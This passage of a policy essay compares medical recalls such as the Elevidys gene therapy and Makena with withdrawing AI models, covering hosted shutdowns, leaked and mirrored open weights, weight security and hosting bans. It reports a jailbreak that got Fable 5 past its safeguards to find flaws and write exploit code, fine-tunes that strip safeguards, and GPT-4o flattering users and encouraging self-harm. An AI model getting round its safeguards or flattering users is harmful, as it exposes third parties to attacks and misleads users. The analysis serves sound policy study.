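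Waiting can also make a lead harder to remove. *Extraction of non-infected redundant pacing and defibrillator leads* quotes a 2017 consensus statement from the Heart Rhythm Society, an American professional body: "a lead will never be easier to extract than it is today". The statement concerned leads that no longer served a purpose, but scar tissue grows around a recalled lead in the same way. At the Cleveland Clinic, extractions caused major complications in 3.7% of patients who had an old, abandoned lead in place, compared with 1.4% of patients overall. However, no randomised trial had compared removing unneeded leads with abandoning them, and none of the small studies the society cited had found better outcomes after removal. A later consensus statement, *Cardiac implantable electronic device upgrades and downgrades*, still treats both choices as valid and recommends that doctor and patient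 decide together.

American law counts monitoring patients as a form of recall, since a firm can take back unsold implants but often not those already in patients. For these patients, a recall may mean only a letter and more frequent check-ups.

### A gene therapy given once

Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, cannot be removed from a patient's body, unlike a heart lead, which a surgeon can at least try to remove. People with this inherited disease lack a working form of dystrophin, a protein that keeps muscle cells intact, and their muscles waste away. Elevidys uses an adeno-associated virus (AAV) to carry a gene for a shortened dystrophin into the patient's cells. After a single infusion, the cells are meant to keep making the protein.

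The FDA first approved Elevidys in June 2023 for boys aged four and five who could still walk. According to Citeline's *Sarepta Obtains Broader DMD Label For Elevidys*, a follow-up trial missed its main goal in October 2023, yet in June 2024 the agency extended the approval to everyone aged four and over who could walk, and provisionally to patients who could not.

In 2025 two boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after receiving the gene therapy Elevidys. In June its manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, stopped supplying it to patients who could not walk. A third patient then died of liver failure in a trial of a different Sarepta therapy that used the same type of virus (AABB, *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths*, 2025). On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, citing its own analysis of the safety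 data (Becker's Hospital Review, *Sarepta to continue shipping gene therapy despite patient deaths*, 2025).

Three days later, Sarepta agreed to suspend US shipments. BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* reported that the company said it needed a good working relationship with the regulator. On 28 July the FDA supported resuming shipments for patients who could walk, after concluding that the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil was unrelated to the treatment. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* called the change scientifically puzzling because the agency's announcement did not address the three deaths that had prompted the pause. Limiting the resumption to patients who could walk had some logic, since both boys who died after Elevidys had lost that ability, but two deaths are weak evidence that the treatment is safe for everyone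 else.

By late 2025 doctors had given Elevidys to more than 1,100 patients, according to Sarepta Therapeutics. Two deaths in that group is a rate of about one in 550. At that rate, the chance of no deaths in a trial of 100 patients would be 83%. The rate must have been higher among patients who couldn't walk, because both deaths were among them.

In November 2025 the FDA approved a new label with its most prominent type of warning and ended the approval for patients who cannot walk. It advised weekly liver tests for at least three months after the infusion and told patients to stay near a suitable hospital for at least two months. This advice gives some protection to people already treated. Both boys who died had needed hospital care within two months of treatment, so doctors know when to look for the liver injury, even though they can't remove its cause.

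Elevidys remained on sale in 2026 for patients who can walk. Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) reported second-quarter sales of $98.1 million, with volumes down because of the narrower label. The company is also trying to regain the patients excluded by that label. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Sarepta Announces Initiation of Screening and Enrollment for ENDEAVOR Cohort 8* (2026) describes a trial in which about 25 patients who cannot walk take the immune-suppressing drug sirolimus to protect the liver. Sarepta expects 12-week results from the full group in early 2027.

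### What regulators do when removal is impossible

Regulators can't retrieve a gene therapy, so they ask for more evidence about how long it will last, and they follow the people who received it. The FDA's main recommendations on follow-up are in *Long Term Follow-Up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020). These recommendations aren't binding, and firms may propose another approach if it complies with the law.

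A firm first assesses whether delayed harm is likely. If the therapy edits the patient's genome, every trial participant should have long-term follow-up. For other therapies given directly to the patient, the firm tests in animals whether the genetic material persists. If it does not, the risk of delayed harm is low. If it does, follow-up is needed when the material inserts itself into the patient's DNA or can lie dormant and reactivate. A firm that doesn't know whether its product persists should test it or assume that it does.

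The recommended length of follow-up varies with the technology:

- 15 years for vectors that insert themselves into DNA (a vector is the virus or other carrier that delivers the gene)
- up to 15 years for genome editing, and for viruses or bacteria that can lie dormant or cause persistent infection
- up to 5 years for AAV, the type of virus in Elevidys

For the first five years, or for the whole follow-up if it is shorter, a clinician should examine each participant at least once a year, and the investigators should record new cancers and new neurological, autoimmune and blood disorders. After that, a yearly telephone call or questionnaire may be enough. The 15-year figure is based on experience from French and British trials of a gene therapy for a severe immune deficiency. The vector inserted its DNA into the children's DNA, and several of them developed a leukaemia-like cancer years after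 treatment, including one who died.

The FDA doesn't require the full fifteen years of follow-up to pass before a gene therapy is sold, because most firms and patients wouldn't wait that long for an approval. It recommends that firms continue the follow-up after approval and says it may ask for a registry that tracks what happens to treated patients. A later draft guidance on monitoring gene therapies after approval, which Mondaq summarises, refers to the same follow-up periods.

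Follow-up can lead to earlier treatment and helps regulators decide whether anyone else should receive the product, but it can be slow and imprecise. In its November 2025 letter to Sarepta, the FDA (2025) judged that ordinary adverse event reports would not be enough to assess the liver risk of Elevidys, and required a study of at least 200 patients. The study runs until October 2029, with a final report due in April 2030. By the rule of three, if none of 200 patients dies, the true death rate could still be as high as 1.5%, roughly eight times the rate of one in 550. The study can measure more common liver injuries but can't show that deaths have become rare.

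A regulator can also start with a narrow group of patients and widen access later. The FDA did this with Elevidys, starting with four- and five-year-old boys who could walk. The two deaths occurred among patients who could not walk, a group it added later, and experience with the first group had been a poor guide to their risk. Starting narrowly limits how many people receive an irreversible treatment before its harms appear, provided that the regulator learns enough from the first group to judge the next.

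The Elevidys case also shows that regulators don't always demand more proof when a treatment is irreversible. The FDA first approved Elevidys on indirect evidence of benefit, because Duchenne is a grave disease that gets steadily worse and patients had few alternatives. Some boys would have lost muscle while waiting for better evidence.

### Accelerated approval and the case of Makena

The FDA first approved Elevidys under accelerated approval. Normally a firm must show that its drug helps patients. Under accelerated approval, the FDA accepts an earlier or indirect sign, such as a change in a protein level, if that sign is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The firm must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the benefit does not appear. That power is part of what makes it acceptable to give patients a drug sooner on weaker evidence.

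Makena shows how slowly the FDA may use that power. Doctors injected the drug, a synthetic version of the hormone progesterone, once a week to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA approved it in 2011 on evidence that Fortune (2023) describes as a small study suggesting that it reduced premature births. The confirmatory trial, whose results came out in 2019, did not confirm the benefit.

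The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the preterm birth drug Makena in 2020. The manufacturer, by then Covis Pharma, asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The presiding officer then wrote a report, and both sides had until 6 March 2023 to respond. On 6 April 2023, two and a half years after the proposal, the FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdrew the approval (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). The decision also covered eight generic applications (FDA notice, 2023).

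Makena had been on the market for 12 years, about four of them after the failed trial. Its possible side effects include blood clots and depression, and women ran those risks for an unconfirmed benefit. Fortune reports that Makena was the first drug approved on early data that the FDA had formally forced off the market. In every earlier case, the manufacturer had agreed to withdraw its drug once the agency made its intention clear. Accelerated approval had therefore depended largely on manufacturers' cooperation, and a company that refused could keep selling its drug for years.

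Congress responded in December 2022 by creating a faster withdrawal procedure. It also addressed the problem earlier in the process, by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before granting accelerated approval.

When the FDA finally withdrew approval of Makena, the withdrawal worked in the usual way. The agency acknowledged that distributors and clinics already had some stock, but a weekly drug soon runs out. Withdrawing accelerated approval from a one-time gene therapy accomplishes less. When the FDA ended the approval of Elevidys for patients who cannot walk, it protected future patients, but those who had already received the infusion kept whatever benefits and risks it carried.

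### The closest comparison for copied weights

Makena resembles a hosted AI model because patients depended on continuing supply, which the supplier could cut off. The one-time gene therapy is the closest of these products to weights that other people have copied. The manufacturer can stop supplying it but cannot take back doses patients have already received, which are meant to keep working for years.

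Elevidys is an imperfect comparison for model weights because patients cannot pass the treatment on. The number of treated patients stops growing when Sarepta stops shipping it, but copies of a model's weights can keep multiplying after the developer has stopped supplying them.

Medical products and copied models also differ in who is harmed. The side effects of a heart lead or a gene therapy affect a patient who accepted the treatment, or whose parents did. The patient's name is in a clinic's records, so doctors can call them in for a liver test. Someone who uses a copied model for fraud harms strangers who never agreed to the risk and are not listed in any registry. Registries and long follow-up are therefore much less useful for published weights. Gathering more evidence and starting with a narrow group of users are still useful if the developer does both before releasing the weights.

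Deleting model weights is quick and injures nobody, whereas removing a recalled heart lead can kill the patient, so doctors hesitate to do it. But doctors generally know who has a recalled lead, while the difficulty with weights is finding everyone who has a copy and getting them to delete it.

A few medical products can multiply, and developers and regulators treat this property with great caution. Developers of gene therapies based on retroviruses remove the virus's ability to reproduce, and the FDA recommends checks for viruses that have regained it. The oral polio vaccine is an exception because it contains a live, weakened virus that can spread from a vaccinated child to other people and, rarely, regain the ability to paralyse. In April 2016, the countries still using the vaccine dropped one of its three strains, type 2, from routine immunisation within about two weeks of each other.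 This was far better coordinated than most of the withdrawals Onakpoya and colleagues counted. Viruses descended from the type 2 strain still caused outbreaks for years, and some of these outbreaks started from emergency campaigns that had to use the same strain again.

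## What happens to the copies when a model is withdrawn

"Taking back" an AI model can mean any of five acts:

1. Ending supply: the developer stops providing the model.
2. Retrieving copies: people who have copies return or delete them.
3. Disabling copies: the copies stay where they are but stop working.
4. Repairing copies: the developer corrects a fault in copies that people already use.
5. Undoing harm: someone reverses the damage the model has already done.

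Withdrawal means ending supply, while recall includes retrieving, disabling or repairing copies. Neither term covers undoing harm. Ending supply was nearly enough with Vioxx, because patients soon used up or returned the tablets they had.

Four cases between 2023 and 2026 show which of these acts are possible for AI models. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a government order, and later restored them with a new filter. Microsoft took down the open-weight language model WizardLM-2 in 2024 and the open-weight speech model VibeVoice-Large in 2025, both after other people had copied them. Meta tried to contain its LLaMA model after the weights leaked in 2023.

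| Act | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (hosted) | WizardLM-2 (open-weight) | VibeVoice-Large (open-weight) | LLaMA (leaked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End supply | Yes, the same day | Only from Microsoft | Only from Microsoft | No, strangers were supplying it |
| Retrieve copies | Not needed, as users had none | No | No | No |
| Disable copies | Yes, for every user | No | No | No |
| Repair copies | Yes, with a new filter | No | No | No |
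| Undo harm | No | No harm documented | No | No |

### A hosted model: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which the company says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is for general use and has strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work.

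At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night and kept its other models running.

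A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the order. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked only as a precaution.

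Anthropic shut off access, which ended supply and disabled the model for existing users at the same time. A drug company cannot do that, because patients still have tablets at home.

Cutting off only some users proved harder. The government had asked for Americans to keep access and foreigners to lose it, but a supplier can only do this if it knows who its customers are. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. These included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

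Anthropic also repaired the model's safeguards by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. The company reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier runs on the provider's side, so it covered every user as soon as the model came back. OpenAI made a simpler repair to a hosted model in April 2025, when it returned GPT-4o to its previous version after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

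The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so outsiders can't tell how much work the fix disrupts. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and users had complained. The 99% figure applies to one technique, and a variation on that technique might work better.

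Nobody could take back what users had obtained in the three days before the shutdown. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it might be able to identify who had asked for an exploit, but it can't retrieve the exploit. A shutdown also has no effect on models that other firms have trained on a hosted model's answers. In September 2026, US agencies said that six China-based firms had extracted abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models in this way, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

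### Whether the shutdown removed the danger

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the order took Fable 5 away from everyone, but the behaviour that prompted the order remained available in Kimi K2.7, which nobody could switch off because its weights were public.

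The company had a commercial interest in that finding, which covers only the behaviour in the report. It doesn't show that Kimi K2.7 could match the underlying model's strongest hacking abilities, which the safeguards were there to protect. An official who learns of one jailbreak may not yet know whether it could lead to something worse, and it can be reasonable to shut a model off while finding out. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre later examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

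The government could reverse its decision, whoever was right. If the shutdown was a mistake, users needlessly lost 19 days of access, and the company lost some revenue and goodwill. Those losses can still be considerable when many people depend on a product. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak, and warned that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases.

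The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by how dangerous the product is, but AI developers have no agreed scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it would start introducing countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity.

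The US government had more legal power over Fable 5 than the FDA had over Vioxx. The FDA can't order the recall of an ordinary drug, but the Commerce Department used export controls to force a shutdown within hours. Before that, according to Politico's reporting as Bove relates it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Export controls are poorly suited to product safety, though, because they restrict foreigners' access and don't address whether a product is dangerous. Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a fair and transparent procedure.

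Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who pointed out that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as those of encryption programs in the 1990s, had generally failed. People could copy those programs and pass them on. The order against Fable 5 took effect because Anthropic's customers had never received the weights.

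### Two open-weight models that Microsoft took down

OpenAI could not have done for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b what it did for GPT-4o. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison and notes that people were downloading the model more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering it, but existing copies would still work. Microsoft has been in that position twice.

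In April 2024 Microsoft researchers in China published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and removed it within hours. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain* describes the team's apology on X. The team said it had not released a model for months, didn't know the new process well, and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces insults, threats and similar material.

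Several people had downloaded the model before Microsoft removed it from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. They soon uploaded their copies to the same sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media.

OctoAI, which was already renting out access to WizardLM-2, kept doing so and had an outside firm run the kind of test that Microsoft had missed. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* gives the model an overall score of 98.33, where higher is better, against 89.46 for Mixtral 8x22B, the model from which the Microsoft team had developed it. OctoAI wanted to sell access, and the overall scores are hard to interpret, since a third model's overall score is lower than its score in every category. But WizardLM-2 did at least as well as Mixtral 8x22B in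 every category except one, where it failed two of 50 prompts. The model Microsoft pulled was probably less toxic than the one it came from, so the case is good evidence of how copying defeats a withdrawal, but not of what happens when the model is dangerous.

Copies of the model remained available after the takedown. More than two years later, in July 2026, alpindale's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, a re-upload on Hugging Face, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. People without suitable hardware could use the model through Featherless, a commercial host that still offered it in May 2026 (*WizardLM 2 8x22B*, 2024).

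The second takedown is closer to Vioxx, because Microsoft acted on what it learned after release. On 25 August 2025 it published VibeVoice, which turns text into up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers and can imitate a voice from a sample recording. Eleven days later it removed the speech-generation code. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) says that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but does not describe those uses.

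Microsoft also removed the larger of the two speech models from Hugging Face that day, according to AEmotionStudio's *VibeVoice*, a page that offers copies of the whole family. AEmotionStudio's copy of that model comes from one that a user had uploaded the day before. The missing code comes from a fork, a copy of the project that volunteers maintain separately. Microsoft left the smaller speech model's weights online.

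brenth82's *VibeVoice*, a copy of the volunteers' fork, includes unofficial code for fine-tuning the model, so someone who looked for VibeVoice after the withdrawal could find new tools for changing the program as well as the original. The uploaders rely on Microsoft's original licence, which allows anyone to copy and modify the work. In Hugging Face's *VibeVoice 7B*, one uploader invites any rights holder who reads the licence differently to send a copyright complaint.

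### How the copies spread

After their withdrawal, WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice first remained available through mirrors, which are full copies under another account or on another site. Making a mirror takes little more than an internet connection and enough disk space. If a site deletes one, the person who posted it can upload the files again elsewhere.

Peer-to-peer sharing does not require a website to store the file. In BitTorrent, the best-known system, users download pieces of the file from other users who have them. A website can delete the link that starts the download, but someone else can post it elsewhere, and the download works as long as the connected users have a complete copy between them.

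People also compress models so that they run on cheaper machines. The largest WizardLM-2 has 141 billion weights, which take up 282 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits (two bytes) each. Rounding each weight to 4 bits cuts this to about 70 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Hugging Face counted 19 compressed versions of the model, according to its page for one of them, XelotX's *WizardLM 2 8x22B GGUF*. A good gaming computer has enough graphics memory for a compressed copy of the larger VibeVoice model, which needs about 13.3 gigabytes according to Hugging Face's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp*.

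Fine-tuning produces another kind of descendant. Some developers publish a complete altered model, while others publish a small file of changes that users combine with the original. For example, mrfakename's add-on *VibeVoice-LoRA-Jenny* is only 787 megabytes. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Compressed and fine-tuned versions are also harder to find, because a search for exact duplicates of the original files misses them.

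Retrieving copies of a model is much harder than retrieving tablets because any copy that remains can be duplicated. If n people have a copy and each independently deletes it on request with probability q, the chance that every copy disappears is q^n. With 1,000 holders who are each 99% likely to comply, this is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%, and on average ten copies would remain. Those ten would be enough to supply everyone who wants the model, whereas a drug company that got back 99% of its tablets would have removed 99% of the danger.

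The people who keep their copies are likely to include those who most want to misuse them, and they may live in countries where neither the developer nor its government has authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse the release.

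Bengio and colleagues think takedowns do some good. When sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face remove a model, many casual wrongdoers won't find another copy, though a motivated person still can.

### Why a fix does not reach them

The developer has no way to send a correction to copies of the weights. A weights file contains only numbers, and the program that runs the model reads it from the user's own disk and can work without an internet connection. A phone app, by contrast, can update itself because it contains software that contacts the maker's server and installs new versions.

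Even people who want a corrected model may have to do more than download it. Anyone using a compressed version needs a new compressed version, and anyone who has fine-tuned the old model must usually repeat the training on the corrected one, then check that it still does the job. Bengio and colleagues point out that firms building an open-weight model into their products also inherit its flaws, and their customers may not know which model they are using.

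Whether people replace their copies depends on the fault. A hospital that learns its model misreads certain X-rays has good reason to install a better version, but a fraudster won't want to swap a model that writes convincing lies for one that refuses. Voluntary repair can therefore deal with many accidental faults in open-weight models if users hear about them, but it does little about deliberate misuse.

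Notifying the people who run copies is also difficult. The FDA's recall letters work because firms keep records of their customers, but a developer of published weights may not know who is running them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that developers have no central point from which to monitor how people use downloaded weights. It suggests looking for indirect signs, such as patterns of abuse on similar hosted models, and monitoring modified versions that people publish, but neither method would reveal a copy that someone runs in private.

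### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models only to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who asked for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. The models came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights, and beat OpenAI's older GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

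Meta tried to control the supply of LLaMA by limiting who received it, much as the FDA lets only certified doctors prescribe some drugs. But a doctor can't manufacture more of the drug, while any researcher who received LLaMA could copy the weights and distribute them worldwide. If each of n recipients has an independent chance r of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − r)^n. With 1,000 recipients and a one in 1,000 chance for each, the chance of a leak is about 63%. Careful vetting lowers r, but having many recipients can cancel the benefit.

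Users quickly put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked for its removal. Meta sent GitHub a copyright complaint, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, dated 20 March 2023. GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories (project folders) because Meta alleged that all or most of the copies infringed as much as the original.

The removal didn't last. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* reports that the affected user filed a counter-notice disputing Meta's copyright claim. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that the site then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner goes to court. Even a lasting removal from GitHub would not have affected the BitTorrent copies.

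Meta changed its policy a few months later, in July 2023, when it let anyone download the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. It has released later Llama models with open weights as well. These releases made containing the first LLaMA largely pointless, but they don't show that leaks are harmless. A company whose leaked model was too dangerous to publish would have had the same few tools to contain it, and they would have worked no better.

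Two incidents in 2026 led to reports of leaks, but neither was a confirmed theft of weights. In April, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, a group of users reached an earlier Anthropic model called Mythos, reportedly by guessing its online location. Someone who finds a hosted model's address can send it requests, which the provider can stop, but does not get a copy of the weights. In September someone offered code from the French developer Mistral for sale. Mistral denied a new breach, and Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, noted that the code looked much like material from a leak in May.

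### Securing weights before anyone copies them

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that everything a developer does before an open-weight release matters more because nobody can reverse the release. A leak can happen before the developer has made any decision about release. In that case, the last choices the developer can reverse are earlier ones about what to train, where to store the weights and who may have them.

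The usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND in 2024. They identified 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises. From this they defined five security levels, according to the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

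- Level 1: amateurs
- Level 2: professionals who attack when they see an easy opportunity
- Level 3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- Level 4: standard operations by leading state cyber agencies
- Level 5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies

Level 5 assumes an attacker with the resources of a state and knowledge years ahead of anything public, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first version of a detailed standard for reaching that level.

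Outsiders know little about which security level the leading laboratories meet. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds roughly to level 3, while others have made no public security commitments. These commitments are weaker evidence than an inspection would be. In *Security*, a talk that the research group FAR.AI published, the speaker notes that laboratories don't state their levels publicly and can offer only a personal estimate.

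The speaker in the same talk says that some weights are still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops, but expects laboratories to confine them increasingly to data centres. Each extra storage location gives an attacker another way to reach the weights. Having fewer copies also makes a full withdrawal possible, because a developer that controls every copy can delete them all. Once a copy leaves its control, the developer can no longer do this, and it may not find out for some time.

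Training matters because a thief gets only what is in the weights. The classifiers that make Fable 5 safer for the public are separate from the weights, so Anthropic's new filter would not affect a stolen copy.

A developer can instead try to keep a dangerous ability out of the weights by removing the relevant material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological dangers, but also one in which it did not work on gpt-oss. Hacking ability may be especially hard to filter out, because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps closely with the knowledge needed to find and fix its flaws.

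## Regaining partial control after weights have spread

A government that can't find every copy of a model can still order the companies that run it for other people to stop. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can run at a useful speed, so most people who wanted to try the model had to go through a company with bigger machines. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that seven companies were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to companies that host models.

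Large firms also use hosting providers. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on the machines of US-based service providers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb's AI assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. An order to Airbnb or its providers could end the company's use of Qwen, even though others would still have the weights.

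### The case for a ban on hosting

MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, builds on this point in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He argues that open-weight models should face the same safety reviews as closed models, and that the reviews would be ineffective unless the government could ban models that fail. But he considers a general ban on open-weight models a terrible idea.

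MacCarthy argues that a ban would hinder criminals too, contrary to the usual objection that it would stop only law-abiding firms. Criminals would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run the model on servers rented from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law reaches all of these. He expects that a ban would push the model underground, where ordinary companies would avoid it as they avoid stolen credit cards. He thinks the real gap is hosts and customers outside American jurisdiction, and he proposes to address it through cooperation, especially with China. He argues that the United States would have more leverage if every model had to meet its safety rules to enter the American market.

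After the LLaMA leak, people shared the weights over BitTorrent without any central host, and someone with suitable hardware can run a model without a cloud provider. Banning a model is therefore less like gun control than like copyright enforcement. When police confiscate a gun, one fewer is in circulation, but deleting one copy of a model leaves the others as easy to duplicate as before. Copyright enforcement keeps pirated films off the main commercial services and makes them less convenient to find, but the films still circulate. A hosting ban could plausibly limit the spread of a dangerous model about as much.

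### Where the law can take hold

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights. He argues that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints", meaning points that users of a model cannot easily avoid.

Published weights are a poor point of control. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that controlled exports of some closed models' weights but exempted publicly released weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Hosted models raise a different legal problem. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 treated access by foreigners as an export. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review doubts that the export regulations cover this, because the Commerce Department had earlier classed cloud computing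 as a service outside them. How international standards apply to AI models is also open to interpretation, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

Chips are easier to control than copied weights, because they are physical goods and few companies can make the most advanced ones. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for data centres that use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China and certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also requires licences for shipping such chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, because buyers there might pass them on. The rule can make it harder for a Chinese company to train models or host them on a large scale. But it depends on who the customer is,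 and it doesn't specify which models a data centre must refuse.

A different power applies directly to hosts. The Commerce Department can restrict information technology from countries it regards as adversaries, and Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that it could use this power to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese services. The department used the power in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel the company to cooperate with the intelligence services. In January 2025 it restricted a whole category of products, technology for internet-connected cars from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Both measures were based on where the products came from, so restricting a dangerous open-weight model from an American developer would require a different law.

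Developers can also gain some control over hosts by contract. Willison quotes a clause in K3's licence that covers businesses that host models for others. If such a business and its affiliates have revenue of more than $20 million over 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot may have added the clause to make money, but a developer could use such an agreement to require hosts to stop offering the model on request. Microsoft could not do this with VibeVoice because it had already given everyone permission to copy and modify the model.

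### Foreign hosts and private copies

If American hosts stopped offering a model, customers could send their requests to a host in another country. Some AI companies already market their independence from American orders. The day after the order against Fable 5, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware, according to Lawfare. A government can forbid its own companies to buy from a foreign host, and most large companies would obey, but it has much less control over an individual with a foreign account.

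China's policy therefore matters a good deal. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability" in a July 2026 speech, and concludes that China has not decided how to balance the two. That month, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. If China adopted them, MacCarthy's proposal for cooperation would look more realistic, though the restrictions would not affect weights that people abroad already have.

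Private copies are harder to control because when someone runs a model on their own machine, there is no host to receive an order. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that restrictions on access may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced abilities from sophisticated actors. Another article in Just Security predicts that export controls on open-source models will be porous, and recommends assessing each model's risks and choosing a suitable form of release.

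In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. Public reports cited by the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) say the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An American order to stop hosting that model would have affected the attacker only if the copy the attacker used was running on an American company's machines.

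### Removing a model from companies that want to comply

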